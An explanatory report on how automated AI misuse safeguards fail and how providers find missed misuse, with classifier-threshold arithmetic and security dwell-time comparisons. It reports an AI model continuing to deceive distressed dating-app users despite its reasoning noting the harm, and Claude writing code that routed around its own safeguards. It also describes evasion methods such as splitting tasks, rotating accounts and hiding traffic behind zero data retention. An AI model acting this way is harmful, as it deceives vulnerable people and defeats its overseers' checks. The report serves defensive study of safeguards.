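# Learning from misuse that slips past automated AI safeguards

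## What does it mean for misuse to slip past an AI provider's safeguards?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to write, translate, program and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. The companies that run the most capable models, called providers, sell access to them through chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and through interfaces that let customers build a model into their own software. Providers forbid some uses, including fraud, malware, weapons work and the covert surveillance of dissidents. They enforce these rules mostly with automated detectors, because no staff could read everything. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's detectors have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

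Some misuse gets past automated safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. An app studio in China used Claude to play invented people on dating apps, and in two weeks these personas talked with at least 25,000 users who thought they were dealing with humans. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and test-fired one. In this report, such a case is called a miss, meaning misuse that the provider's automated safeguards did not stop or did not bring to effective action. The definition deliberately includes both requests that no detector flagged and requests that a detector flagged but nobody followed up. It excludes models that do harm without a user's prompting, which is a different problem.

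### The layers around a model

The innermost safeguard is the model's own refusal. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, then test that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the model comply anyway. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks about hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it would not stop a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation is only a rough illustration of why providers don't rely on refusals alone.

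Classifiers are other models, usually smaller or more specialised than the main one, that score a request, a reply or a whole account for likely misuse. Anthropic runs several at once, each for one type of harm. When a score passes a threshold, the system can add instructions that steer the reply, cut the reply off, or hand the conversation to a less capable model, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls a "fallback".

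A real-time classifier has to be fast enough not to keep users waiting, and it has to use little enough computation to run on every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that needs less than a fortieth of the computation of its developers' earlier design. Slower classifiers can read the same conversations afterwards. Anthropic argues in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that these offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they don't face the same limits on delay and computation. However, they run too late to stop the reply.

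Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across conversations. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, so that it has a chance of detecting an influence operation made of many innocuous posts. OpenAI combines signals for a similar reason. In the hard test conversations about self-harm and violence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

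Staff then review flagged conversations and decide whether to warn the user, ban the account or do nothing. In rare cases the provider makes a referral, which is a report to the police or another authority. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* sets the threshold for referral at an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and leaves the criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack.

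The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a threat gets through only where the holes line up. If three layers each missed one case in five and failed independently, together they would miss one in 125.

One safeguard often doesn't catch what another misses. Anthropic found one Iranian user whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten, but the safeguards did less well once the user broke the work into small, harmless-looking web-development jobs. Splitting up a project this way weakens both the refusal and the classifier. Human review may not help either. In OpenAI's work against child sexual exploitation, expert reviewers see a case only after a classifier has flagged it, so they never see the cases it misses. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*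 lists reports from users and outsiders alongside automated detection, but these reports can reveal misuse only if someone outside the company has noticed it. Bengio and colleagues point to important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world.

### Thresholds and the price of catching more

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are misuse. The prevalence of misuse, meaning its share of all activity, is then 0.1%. A classifier gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1, and the provider flags those that score above a threshold it chooses. The numbers below are invented.

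| | Flagged, threshold 0.9 | Not flagged, threshold 0.9 | Flagged, threshold 0.5 | Not flagged, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (1,000) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 100 |
| Innocent (999,000) | 999 | 998,001 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Flagged misuse is a true positive, and a flagged innocent conversation is a false positive. Unflagged misuse is a false negative, and an unflagged innocent conversation is a true negative. Recall and precision summarise the classifier's performance. Recall is the share of all misuse that it catches, or true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that are misuse, or true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.

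At a threshold of 0.9, recall is 60% and precision is 600 out of 1,599, about 38%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 90%, because misuse that looked only somewhat suspicious is now flagged. Precision falls to about 8%, because innocent conversations that looked somewhat suspicious are flagged too, and there are vastly more innocent conversations than misuse. The provider catches 300 more cases of misuse but also raises 8,991 more false alarms, roughly 30 for each extra catch. Someone has to review those false alarms, or innocent users such as nurses and security engineers will get unexplained refusals.

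Precision also depends on prevalence. If misuse made up 1% of conversations instead of 0.1%, the same classifier at the same threshold of 0.9 would have a precision of about 86%. A detector that does well on a test set with many harmful examples can therefore overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms when it runs on ordinary traffic.

Providers make this trade in practice. In a post on the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway so that fewer dangerous ones slip by. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the same model's biology safeguards, and in its tests the number of fallbacks fell by about 85%. Either a better classifier or a looser threshold could produce such a drop, but only a better classifier can reduce false positives without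 letting more misuse through. A company can also improve the classifier and move the threshold at the same time. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide margin because of the model's greater hacking ability, and still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

All these measures depend on whether misuse is counted by request or by operation. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the Yemeni group's requests, which is a mixed record, but the operation as a whole was a miss until Anthropic's investigators found it and banned the accounts. For most of the harms at issue, the operation is probably the better unit, since a weapons programme doesn't need every request to succeed. Operations are also much harder to count, because someone first has to work out which requests and accounts belong together.

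### Five kinds of miss

A false negative in the table is a conversation that scored too low. Misuse can also escape at other points in the chain:

- Nothing scored the activity. A platform for virologists in regions that Anthropic does not serve hid its content behind zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no text of requests and replies.
- The activity scored below the threshold. A Moscow procurement manager had Claude draft price enquiries and tender documents, apparently for Russian defence customers, and each request looked mundane by itself.
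- A detector flagged the activity, but staff wrongly dismissed it or did too little. OpenAI had banned the account of the future attacker months before the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, without telling the police.
- A banned user came back. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it traced to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was copying Claude's reasoning to train its own models, the traffic moved to a second pool of accounts.
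- The rules or the classifier's scope did not cover the activity. A researcher's redesign of toxins went largely unimpeded past Anthropic's biology classifier, by design, because the company had built it to keep known weapons out of the hands of novices.

These cases are worth separating because they need different fixes. A lower threshold would not have helped against Alibaba's second pool of accounts, and a better classifier does not help if the reviewer who reads its flags closes the case. Retraining a classifier to catch what it was never supposed to catch is a change of policy, and someone should decide whether to make that change before the retraining starts.

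Real cases can be hard to assign to one item on the list. Zero data retention removes the stored text that slower checks and human investigators would need later, but a real-time classifier may still score each request as it arrives. The same traffic may therefore have been scored too low by one layer and not scored at all by another. Anthropic also does not give the classifier scores in the procurement case, so it is an inference, based on how ordinary the requests looked, that they fell below a threshold.

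The dating apps are even harder to classify. No single exchange revealed the deception, because the instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play service. Yet in a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, some with users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model's written reasoning mentioned the harm and the model still replied in character. Whether that counts as a low score or a warning that nobody acted on depends on whether anything was monitoring the reasoning at the time. Bengio and colleagues list a model's intermediate reasoning among the things a monitor can check, along with its inputs, outputs and internal computations.

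### Why a miss leaves no alert

When a detector flags a conversation, it leaves a record of the score, the time, the account and often a reviewer's note. When it misses misuse, the provider may still have the conversation, but nothing distinguishes it from the harmless ones. At the threshold of 0.9 in the table, the 400 misses are among 998,401 unflagged conversations, or about one in every 2,500. The provider can calculate the detector's precision by checking what it flagged, but it can't calculate recall without knowing the number of false negatives.

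Counts of flags and bans are the figures most readily available to providers, but they are hard to interpret because they leave out the misuse that was missed. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misuse and the provider catches 60% of them, or 600. If misuse doubles while users learn to avoid the classifier and the share caught drops to 30%, the provider again catches 600. The number of catches hasn't changed, but the number of misses has risen from 400 to 1,400.

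Testing before release partly avoids this problem, because the testers know which requests are harmful. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its weapons classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four of them got answers to all eight. In more than 1,700 hours of later attacks on the *Constitutional Classifiers++* system, nobody found a single technique that reliably extracted highly detailed answers to every target question. These tests measure roughly the right kind of resistance for a would-be weapon-maker who needs weeks of consistent help. But they cover only the attacks that the testers tried, on questions that Anthropic had written in advance. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and might be less robust. The tests also don't cover a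 user who comes back under a new name, or a use that nobody thought to forbid.

Providers therefore have to learn about misses in live use from sources other than the detector that missed them. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group, and it investigated a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. In other cases, its own investigators went looking for misuse. The published cases include only misses that somebody eventually found, and Anthropic says it chose them as the most notable and novel, not as typical. They are useful for understanding how safeguards fail but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

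Computer security teams and hospital researchers have faced the same problem for decades, and both have developed ways to measure what their own systems miss. Security teams know that their alarms miss intruders, so they measure dwell time, the time from break-in to discovery, and security firms publish the figures. Hospital researchers review patients' records for harm and compare what they find with what staff reported. AI providers have barely begun to do this kind of measurement in public.

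The comparisons have limits. An intruder breaks into the defender's machines and tends to leave traces there, such as altered files or strange logins, which an investigator may find months later. AI misuse usually does its damage somewhere else, to someone who has no dealings with the provider. Anthropic says it can see influence operations while they are being built on Claude, but not after they go live.

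Hospitals have the harmed patient in the building and a chart to reread, and they mostly don't face an opponent. A nurse who doesn't report a medication error is usually busy or worried, whereas people who misuse AI probe its safeguards for weaknesses. One AI lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning, and then ran a larger campaign with the few that had worked. Against people like that, a measured recall figure can soon go out of date.

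## How do AI providers find misuse that their detectors missed?

Many of the cases above come from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means secretly training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. The report contains 44 cases, counting each tracked group and each biology case study once. Anthropic gives some account of how it found the activity in 14 of them. In the other 30, it says only that it "identified" or "detected" something and then banned the accounts.

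| Area | Cases | Internal investigation | Internal detections | Outside tip | Classifier block | No route stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Influence operations | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Fraud | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Biological misuse | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
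| Distillation | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 44 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 30 |

The table probably reflects writing habits as much as anything else. In the chapter on influence operations, Anthropic says it will explain how it found each case, and it does so for all nine. It doesn't say this in the chapters on hacking and surveillance, and it never explains there how it found a case. "Internal investigation" also explains little, because investigators need a first clue, such as a name, a complaint or an odd batch of new accounts. Anthropic identifies that clue in only three cases, two of which began with tips and one with a blocked request. It found a Malaysian election-manipulation platform and a group of Russian state-media editors through "internal detections". If that means automated alarms, the detectors caught these two late rather than missing them completely.

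OpenAI publishes more often but reveals no more about how it finds misuse. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven named operations and credits an outside lead for one. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts from China without explaining how the company found them.

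Companies have a decent reason to be vague about how they caught a group, since explaining it helps the next group avoid being caught. But this means outsiders cannot tell which routes find the most misuse. It is even harder to tell because companies publish only some of their cases. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel, and OpenAI calls its account of Chinese government-linked users a "limited snapshot". If user complaints had led either company to a thousand routine fraud accounts, it might well have left them all out. The published cases are therefore useful mainly for learning what each route can find.

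### Searching without an alert

In threat hunting, analysts search for harmful activity that has raised no alert. They start from a suspicion, such as that somebody is using Claude to build guided weapons, and look for accounts that fit it. Anthropic says that investigations into suspected weapons development led it to the rocket builders in Yemen, a Russian team programming a swarm of attack drones, and two users in China. One of the users in China was drafting the specification for an anti-torpedo system. The other was building software to plan attacks on air defences, and partway through the project changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

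Hunting suits projects like these because each request can pass for ordinary engineering, and the purpose becomes clear only when someone reads many requests together. Even then, much of an operation may look innocent. Anthropic tied nine accounts to the drone team, and eight of them had done only normal freelance work.

Investigators also get help from the people they are looking for, who sometimes reveal who they are or what they do. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. OpenAI reports that a scam worker in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Relying on such disclosures probably skews what investigators find towards careless users. Anthropic makes a similar point about biology, where it treats openly stated malice as a sign that the user isn't very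 sophisticated. When users keep the purpose of their work out of the conversation, investigators have little more than account details and the general pattern of requests to go on.

Hunters also mostly find the misuse they think to look for. Conventional weapons are a new subject in Anthropic's 2026 report, and the company says it has identified these users since its previous report in November 2025. Weapons developers may have started using Claude around then, or some may already have been using it when nobody was searching for them. The published cases fit either explanation.

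Google's Threat Intelligence Group started with state-backed hackers and influence operators it was already tracking. For *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), it examined what they had asked Gemini, Google's model, using both analysts and language models to read the requests. This method can uncover requests that no classifier would flag, because it looks at who is asking. It also suits Google, which has long tracked such groups through its other products and its security business. It won't find people nobody is tracking yet, such as those running a new scam centre or a lone hobbyist.

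In a look-back, a provider searches stored activity using a new detector, rule or piece of knowledge. The clearest published example is Anthropic's sweep of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. The sweep found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both peaceful and harmful use. Claude's help with those ranged from tidying documents to real research assistance.

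The sweep started from a defined body of activity, so it turned up harmless projects along with worrying ones and gives a rough idea of how mixed the traffic is. In that respect it is more informative than the case studies. But Anthropic gives no exact number for the worrying projects and doesn't describe how it decided which activity belonged to which institution. The second omission matters more, because the sweep would have missed scientists who had hidden their affiliation well.

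Look-backs can find many old misses at once, including misuse that scored below the threshold or that the rules did not yet cover. But they can't recover text that the provider never kept, and someone must first learn what to search for, which is sometimes just an email address. In 2025 OpenAI banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had described publicly. At least one ChatGPT account was reportedly registered with an address that had also sent phishing emails. OpenAI doesn't say whether it found the accounts through that address or noticed the match afterwards, but any provider could run such a search within minutes of reading another firm's report.

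### Following a thread

The discovery Anthropic describes most fully began in May 2026, when its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, which means altering the virus to give it new or stronger properties. Mosquitoes spread chikungunya, which can cause severe pain for months and has no licensed treatment. The applicants wanted to study how the virus could spread better and evade the immune system, and to select for variants that caused worse disease in animals. Such work might help with vaccines, but it might also produce a more dangerous virus. Because chikungunya circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak.

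Anthropic opened a threat investigation even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request and, by the usual measures, nothing had gone wrong. The reviewers were worried because the application suggested that civilian researchers were behind the project, while the work was to take place at a military research institute.

The investigators found that the request would normally have come through the virologists' platform mentioned earlier, which hid its content behind zero data retention. The platform served dozens of life scientists, many with ties to civilian or military institutions, and disguised the origin of their traffic to get around Anthropic's regional blocks. However, its developers also used Claude for their own programming, through unauthorised resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention arrangement. This is probably how Anthropic learned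 so much about a service whose conversations it couldn't read, although it doesn't say so. The developers described academic researchers as customers bothered by Claude's classifiers, and had built a mechanism to send sensitive requests to a competitor's model instead.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, helped partners take down the relays that disguised the traffic, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

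The developers then changed the platform to route biology questions to more permissive models, and added a test to check that prompts Claude would reject were never sent to Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit papers from the chikungunya project. These papers now described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. Anthropic inferred from them that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

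The investigation in this case went better than the enforcement. Starting from one blocked request, Anthropic found a whole platform, which is far more than the classifier could have found by itself. But the ban kept the operator out for only days, and Claude then helped the operator avoid Claude's own safeguards. Because Anthropic kept looking after the ban, the operator's new activity did help clarify its earlier findings.

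In one OpenAI case, a refusal alone would have been just as misleading. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model declined. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's investigators then searched the open internet and found posts with a hashtag named in the status report, though hardly anyone had seen them.

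Following links from a caught account to related ones works well against operations that use many accounts and against banned users who come back. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. An account that handles only a fraction of such a job may look harmless until a shared server, payment card or set of instructions links it to the others. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic used technical details from the first account to map the rest of the operation.

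This method needs a known case to start from, though, and it misses any misuser with no tie to one. It can also link unrelated people. Some of the fraudulent accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies. A reseller used another account as a relay to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was writing a grant application on poxviruses. Investigators can identify a reseller from such a link but learn little about its customers. In its June 2026 case, OpenAI found that one X account had images in common with a Chinese network it had exposed earlier, but it called the overlap insufficient to establish a connection.

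### Tips from other companies and authorities

A tip can give a model provider knowledge it lacks about what happened outside its own service. In a case it named "No Bell", OpenAI began investigating a Russian-linked user after a lead from Meta. The user was writing long articles about African politics, which is a normal use of a chatbot. But Meta could see that some of the text appeared on Facebook pages posing as news outlets in Kenya, Ghana and elsewhere, and that people in Russia and Ukraine managed some of these pages. Many of the articles appeared under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a University of Bergen graduate, but OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists.

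The requests in the Kenyan operation were similarly bland. A single user ordered batches of exactly 50 tweets that praised a government minister or described the opposition as falling apart, and used the same template to advertise shops. A classifier that flagged every request for 50 tweets would mostly catch marketing staff. Anthropic found the operation after OpenAI shared a tip about banned users who had returned to ChatGPT, which gave Anthropic a reason to look for suspicious activity in Kenya.

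AI companies may be especially useful to one another because misusers tend to combine several models. The studio behind the fake dating apps used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for short replies and pictures, so Anthropic told those companies. When the Chinese company Zhipu was copying the hacking abilities of another American company's model, it used Claude to grade the copied answers, so Anthropic could see signs of misuse that was happening mainly on another company's service. Companies can also share such information through published reports, though more slowly. OpenAI learned from an Anthropic report that an influence operation on Anthropic's service came from the same actor as "A2Z", a network OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

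Tips can reveal nearly every kind of missed misuse, including misuse that the provider scored as harmless, if someone else has noticed it. They are more likely to expose scams and propaganda, which have to reach the public to work and which many other companies watch for. Outsiders see much less of a government's surveillance software or a weapons project. Partners can also miss the same misuse, especially if they all train their detectors on the same well-known cases.

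AI providers almost never credit authorities with tips in their published accounts. Anthropic often mentions passing information to governments, but it doesn't credit a government with the first clue in any of its 44 cases. Officials may well send tips and ask providers not to disclose them. They also publish warnings that providers could use to search for misuse. The FBI issued an alert about a scam in which fake law firms offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams, and OpenAI banned the accounts behind the scam. It is unclear whether the alert helped OpenAI find them.

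### Users, victims and outside researchers

In 2025, a scam operation probably based in Cambodia sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, including that of an OpenAI investigator. The messages invited people to join a WhatsApp group where half a dozen accounts chatted excitedly about investing. The scammers had written every account's messages and translated the whole conversation from Chinese at once. This was the second such lucky discovery that OpenAI reported that year, though luck was only part of it, because an operation that texts thousands of strangers will eventually reach someone who knows where to report it.

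People also tell ChatGPT about scams, without meaning to report them to OpenAI, when they paste in a suspicious message and ask if it is genuine. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. In every scam operation it had disrupted since its previous report, it saw ChatGPT help people recognise the scam correctly. Evidently, OpenAI can link a scam it has already found to users' questions about it. In principle, it could also find new scams by comparing the suspicious messages users paste in with messages that other accounts have drafted. This might uncover a lot of fraud, but it would mean using people's private questions as evidence. OpenAI doesn't say that it does this.

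User reports work poorly when victims don't know that anything is wrong, as with the fake dating apps. The operators' software kept track of users who had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot. When a security service is analysing someone's phone records, that person has no reason to write to an AI company. A weapon under development has no victims yet to report it. A customer whose access key has been stolen may notice the extra use on the bill, but one French-speaking hacker rotated among many stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic.

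Even people close to an operation may not notice anything to report. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives apparently controlled through an invented person. Its local employees seem to have believed in the work. Much of what it published was their own research rather than AI text, so readers would have found few signs of machine writing in those articles.

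Outside researchers have the time and local knowledge to find misuse that providers miss. The tip that led Anthropic to the Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic came from the All Eyes on Wagner project, which had shown that Wagner created and funded a radio station in the capital in 2017. Most of the material the Russian user produced with Claude looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, so a detector could find little evidence of misuse in the content alone. The researchers knew who was behind the station and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

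Researchers can also check a provider's conclusions. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a Chinese network that was attacking the president of the Philippines, the news site Philstar.com independently found part of the network still posting on X, so the ban had not ended the operation. In another case, the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers showed that a Russian network's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered its estimate of the network's reach. But outside researchers mostly see what an operation publishes, so they are less helpful with misuse that stays inside a laboratory or a ministry.

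Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, can show a provider that a safeguard can fail, perhaps before anyone has used the flaw to do harm, but they don't identify people who have already exploited it. To find those people, the provider needs to search past activity for the newly reported technique. People who collect bounties may also be attackers. One hacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the hacker had also broken into and extorted.

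Providers also learn of missed misuse from news of real-world harm, though everyone would prefer not to rely on this because it comes after the damage. Such news can reveal misuse that every other route missed. It can also reveal poor follow-up, as it did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when OpenAI had already banned the attacker's account. But it helps a provider only if it includes a name, an email address or a distinctive method to search for. An anonymous theft of passenger records is much harder to look up than a named attacker, unless a security firm publishes the technical traces. In July 2026 Microsoft described a campaign that hijacked hotel WiFi to infect guests' devices, and Anthropic later tied the same method to a Russian espionage group that had used Claude. Anthropic doesn't say which company found the activity first.

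### Finding misuse that nobody has named

All these routes start with some idea of what is wrong, even if it is only a victim's complaint. To notice an entirely new kind of misuse, a provider needs a general picture of how people use its AI, preferably without its staff reading private conversations.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A language model first extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as the task and the language. The system converts the task descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar tasks getting similar numbers, and groups those that are close together. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and is instructed to leave out personal details. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse, from broad subjects down to narrow tasks. To protect privacy, it drops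 groups with too few users or conversations.

Analysts don't have to define a type of misuse beforehand, because they can notice a group of conversations that looks strange. In 2024 Clio drew attention to a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Their coordinated pattern broke the rules, although no single conversation did. When Anthropic compared Clio's judgements with those of its ordinary classifiers, it found that the classifiers sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked for a translation, and sometimes flagged innocent people, such as job seekers who had pasted in their own CVs.

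Anthropic has since used Clio mostly to study ordinary use, including in its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. Its 2025 description of its safeguards still lists grouping conversations by topic among its monitoring tools. Anthropic doesn't credit Clio with any of the 44 cases in its 2026 threat report, though Clio seems well suited to finding some of them. The dating-app studio sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and a group of that size might have seemed odd to an analyst even though the individual exchanges did not.

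Clustering is much less promising for rare misuse. The minimum group size that protects the privacy of someone asking an unusual question also hides a weapons developer whose project resembles nobody else's. If the system puts that project into a larger group, the group may have a title such as "debug flight-control software" and consist mostly of work by thousands of students and drone hobbyists, so an analyst would have little reason to open it.

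## How long does undetected activity last before someone finds it?

However a provider discovers misuse, the activity has usually been going on for a while, and the worst of the harm may already have happened. AI providers publish very little about how long misuse goes undetected. Computer security firms have published a similar measure for intrusions, called dwell time, since about 2010. Their experience shows that the measure can be useful but can also easily mislead.

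### Counting the days

Dwell time is the number of days from the earliest sign of a break-in to its discovery. Security investigators usually arrive after someone has noticed the intruder, and they work backwards through login records, altered files and network logs to find that first sign. If a thief first used a stolen password on 1 March and the company noticed on 15 March, the dwell time was 14 days.

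Fourteen days is also the median time that attacks went undetected in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the latest in a long-running series of reports from Mandiant, an investigations firm owned by Google. The report covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated between January and December 2025, in more than 500,000 hours of work. The median was 11 days in 2024. In 52% of the 2025 cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself. An outsider, such as the police or a security company, alerted it in 34%, and the attacker did so in the other 14%, typically with a ransom note.

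The medians below are in days. Mandiant separates internal discovery from outside notice only from 2015 onwards.

| Year | All cases | Internal discovery | Notice from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

Intrusions go undetected for far less time than they used to, but the time still varies widely within a single year. In 2025, 41.5% of intrusions were found within a week, while about 38% went undetected for more than a month and 6% for more than a year. The median for espionage was 122 days.

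It was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime. These workers are probably the closest parallel to AI misuse in Mandiant's data. The employer gives them a valid account, so they don't need to break in, and much of what they do with the account presumably looks like normal work. An AI provider has the same difficulty detecting a paying customer who does weapons work between ordinary programming tasks.

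### Why a short median can mislead

Suppose 100 intrusions begin on the same day. The victims discover 60 of them on day 10 and 30 on day 200, and never discover the other 10. An analyst who counts the known cases on day 90 reports a median dwell time of 10 days, even though 40 intruders are still inside.

Waiting longer doesn't correct the median. After day 200 the analyst knows of 90 cases, but the median is still 10 days because 60 of them were found quickly. The mean is more informative here, since it rises from 10 days to about 73. Neither figure includes the 10 intrusions that nobody discovers.

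Mandiant counts the cases it investigates in a given year, whenever they began, so slow cases eventually enter its figures. But when attacks are becoming more common, this method overstates the share that are discovered quickly. Suppose that victims discover half of all intrusions within days and the other half after exactly two years, and that the number of intrusions doubles annually, from 100 to 200 to 400. In the third year, victims discover 200 of the new intrusions and 50 from the first year. Four-fifths of that year's discoveries are quick, although only half of all intrusions are discovered quickly. AI misuse has probably been growing along with AI use, so a provider that counted this way could appear to detect misuse faster than it does.

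Mandiant's clients aren't a random sample of victims either, because they all learned of a break-in and hired an outside firm to investigate it. The median may be too long because it leaves out victims that dealt with a minor intrusion themselves. It also leaves out victims that still don't know about their break-in, which makes it too short. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, lowers the dwell-time figures because its operators have to reveal themselves to collect the money. In 2025, victims learned of 44% of ransomware cases from the attacker, after a median of five days. Mandiant's breakdown suggests that the spread of ransomware doesn't explain most of the decline in dwell time in recent years. Of the 2025 intrusions without ransomware, 40.5% were discovered within a week, compared with 15% of all intrusions in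 2018. Defenders have probably become faster at finding intruders who try to stay hidden, unless Mandiant's clients have changed a lot since 2018.

Mandiant's figures include intrusions that were discovered quickly because the attacker left a ransom note. An AI provider's figures would have no equivalent, because someone who uses a model to write propaganda or design a rocket has nothing to gain from telling the provider.

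The mix of cases also changes from year to year. Mandiant attributes the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers, and espionage groups grew from 8% to 16% of the groups it encountered. In *M-Trends 2026*, a post announcing the report, Kutscher (2026) instead says that attackers are probably getting better at evading defences. Both explanations may be true, but a larger share of slow cases would raise the median even if no attacker had improved, and the median for internal discoveries fell by a day.

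A change in the mix can even make better security look worse. If stronger defences prevented 35 of the 60 quick intrusions in the example of 100, the victims would discover 25 intrusions on day 10 and 30 on day 200. The median would jump from 10 days to 200, although there would be fewer intrusions and none would last longer than before. A company that judged its security team by the median would wrongly conclude that the team was doing worse.

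Outsiders mostly report intrusions that the organisation's own alarms have already missed, and these are likely to be harder to detect. The 2025 medians of 9 days for internal discovery and 25 days for outside discovery therefore don't show that in-house detection is nearly three times as fast. Hiring more in-house analysts might not bring the cases that outsiders now report down to nine days.

The apparent rise in the median for intrusions discovered by outsiders, from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, may also be misleading. Mandiant's long-run chart of who discovers intrusions counts attackers' notices as external, and these come early. If the 2024 median included them and the 2025 median did not, some of the increase comes from a change of definition. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since Mandiant gives the 2025 median for outside organisations alone as 26 days in one chart and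 25 in the text.

### Alerts that nobody follows up

Intruders sometimes stay for months even though an automated rule raised an alert about them early. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions, using such alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to real attacks, or about two to thirteen alerts a day. Another 49% correctly matched the activity that the rule described, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. At one minute per alert, reviewing even the quietest day's alerts would take 400 hours, or 50 people working eight-hour shifts.

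The figure in the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reflects how SOC staff see their alarms and isn't a measured rate. It also depends on what counts as false. When an administrator runs an unusual command for good reasons, the rule that flags it has worked as written, but someone has still wasted time on the alert.

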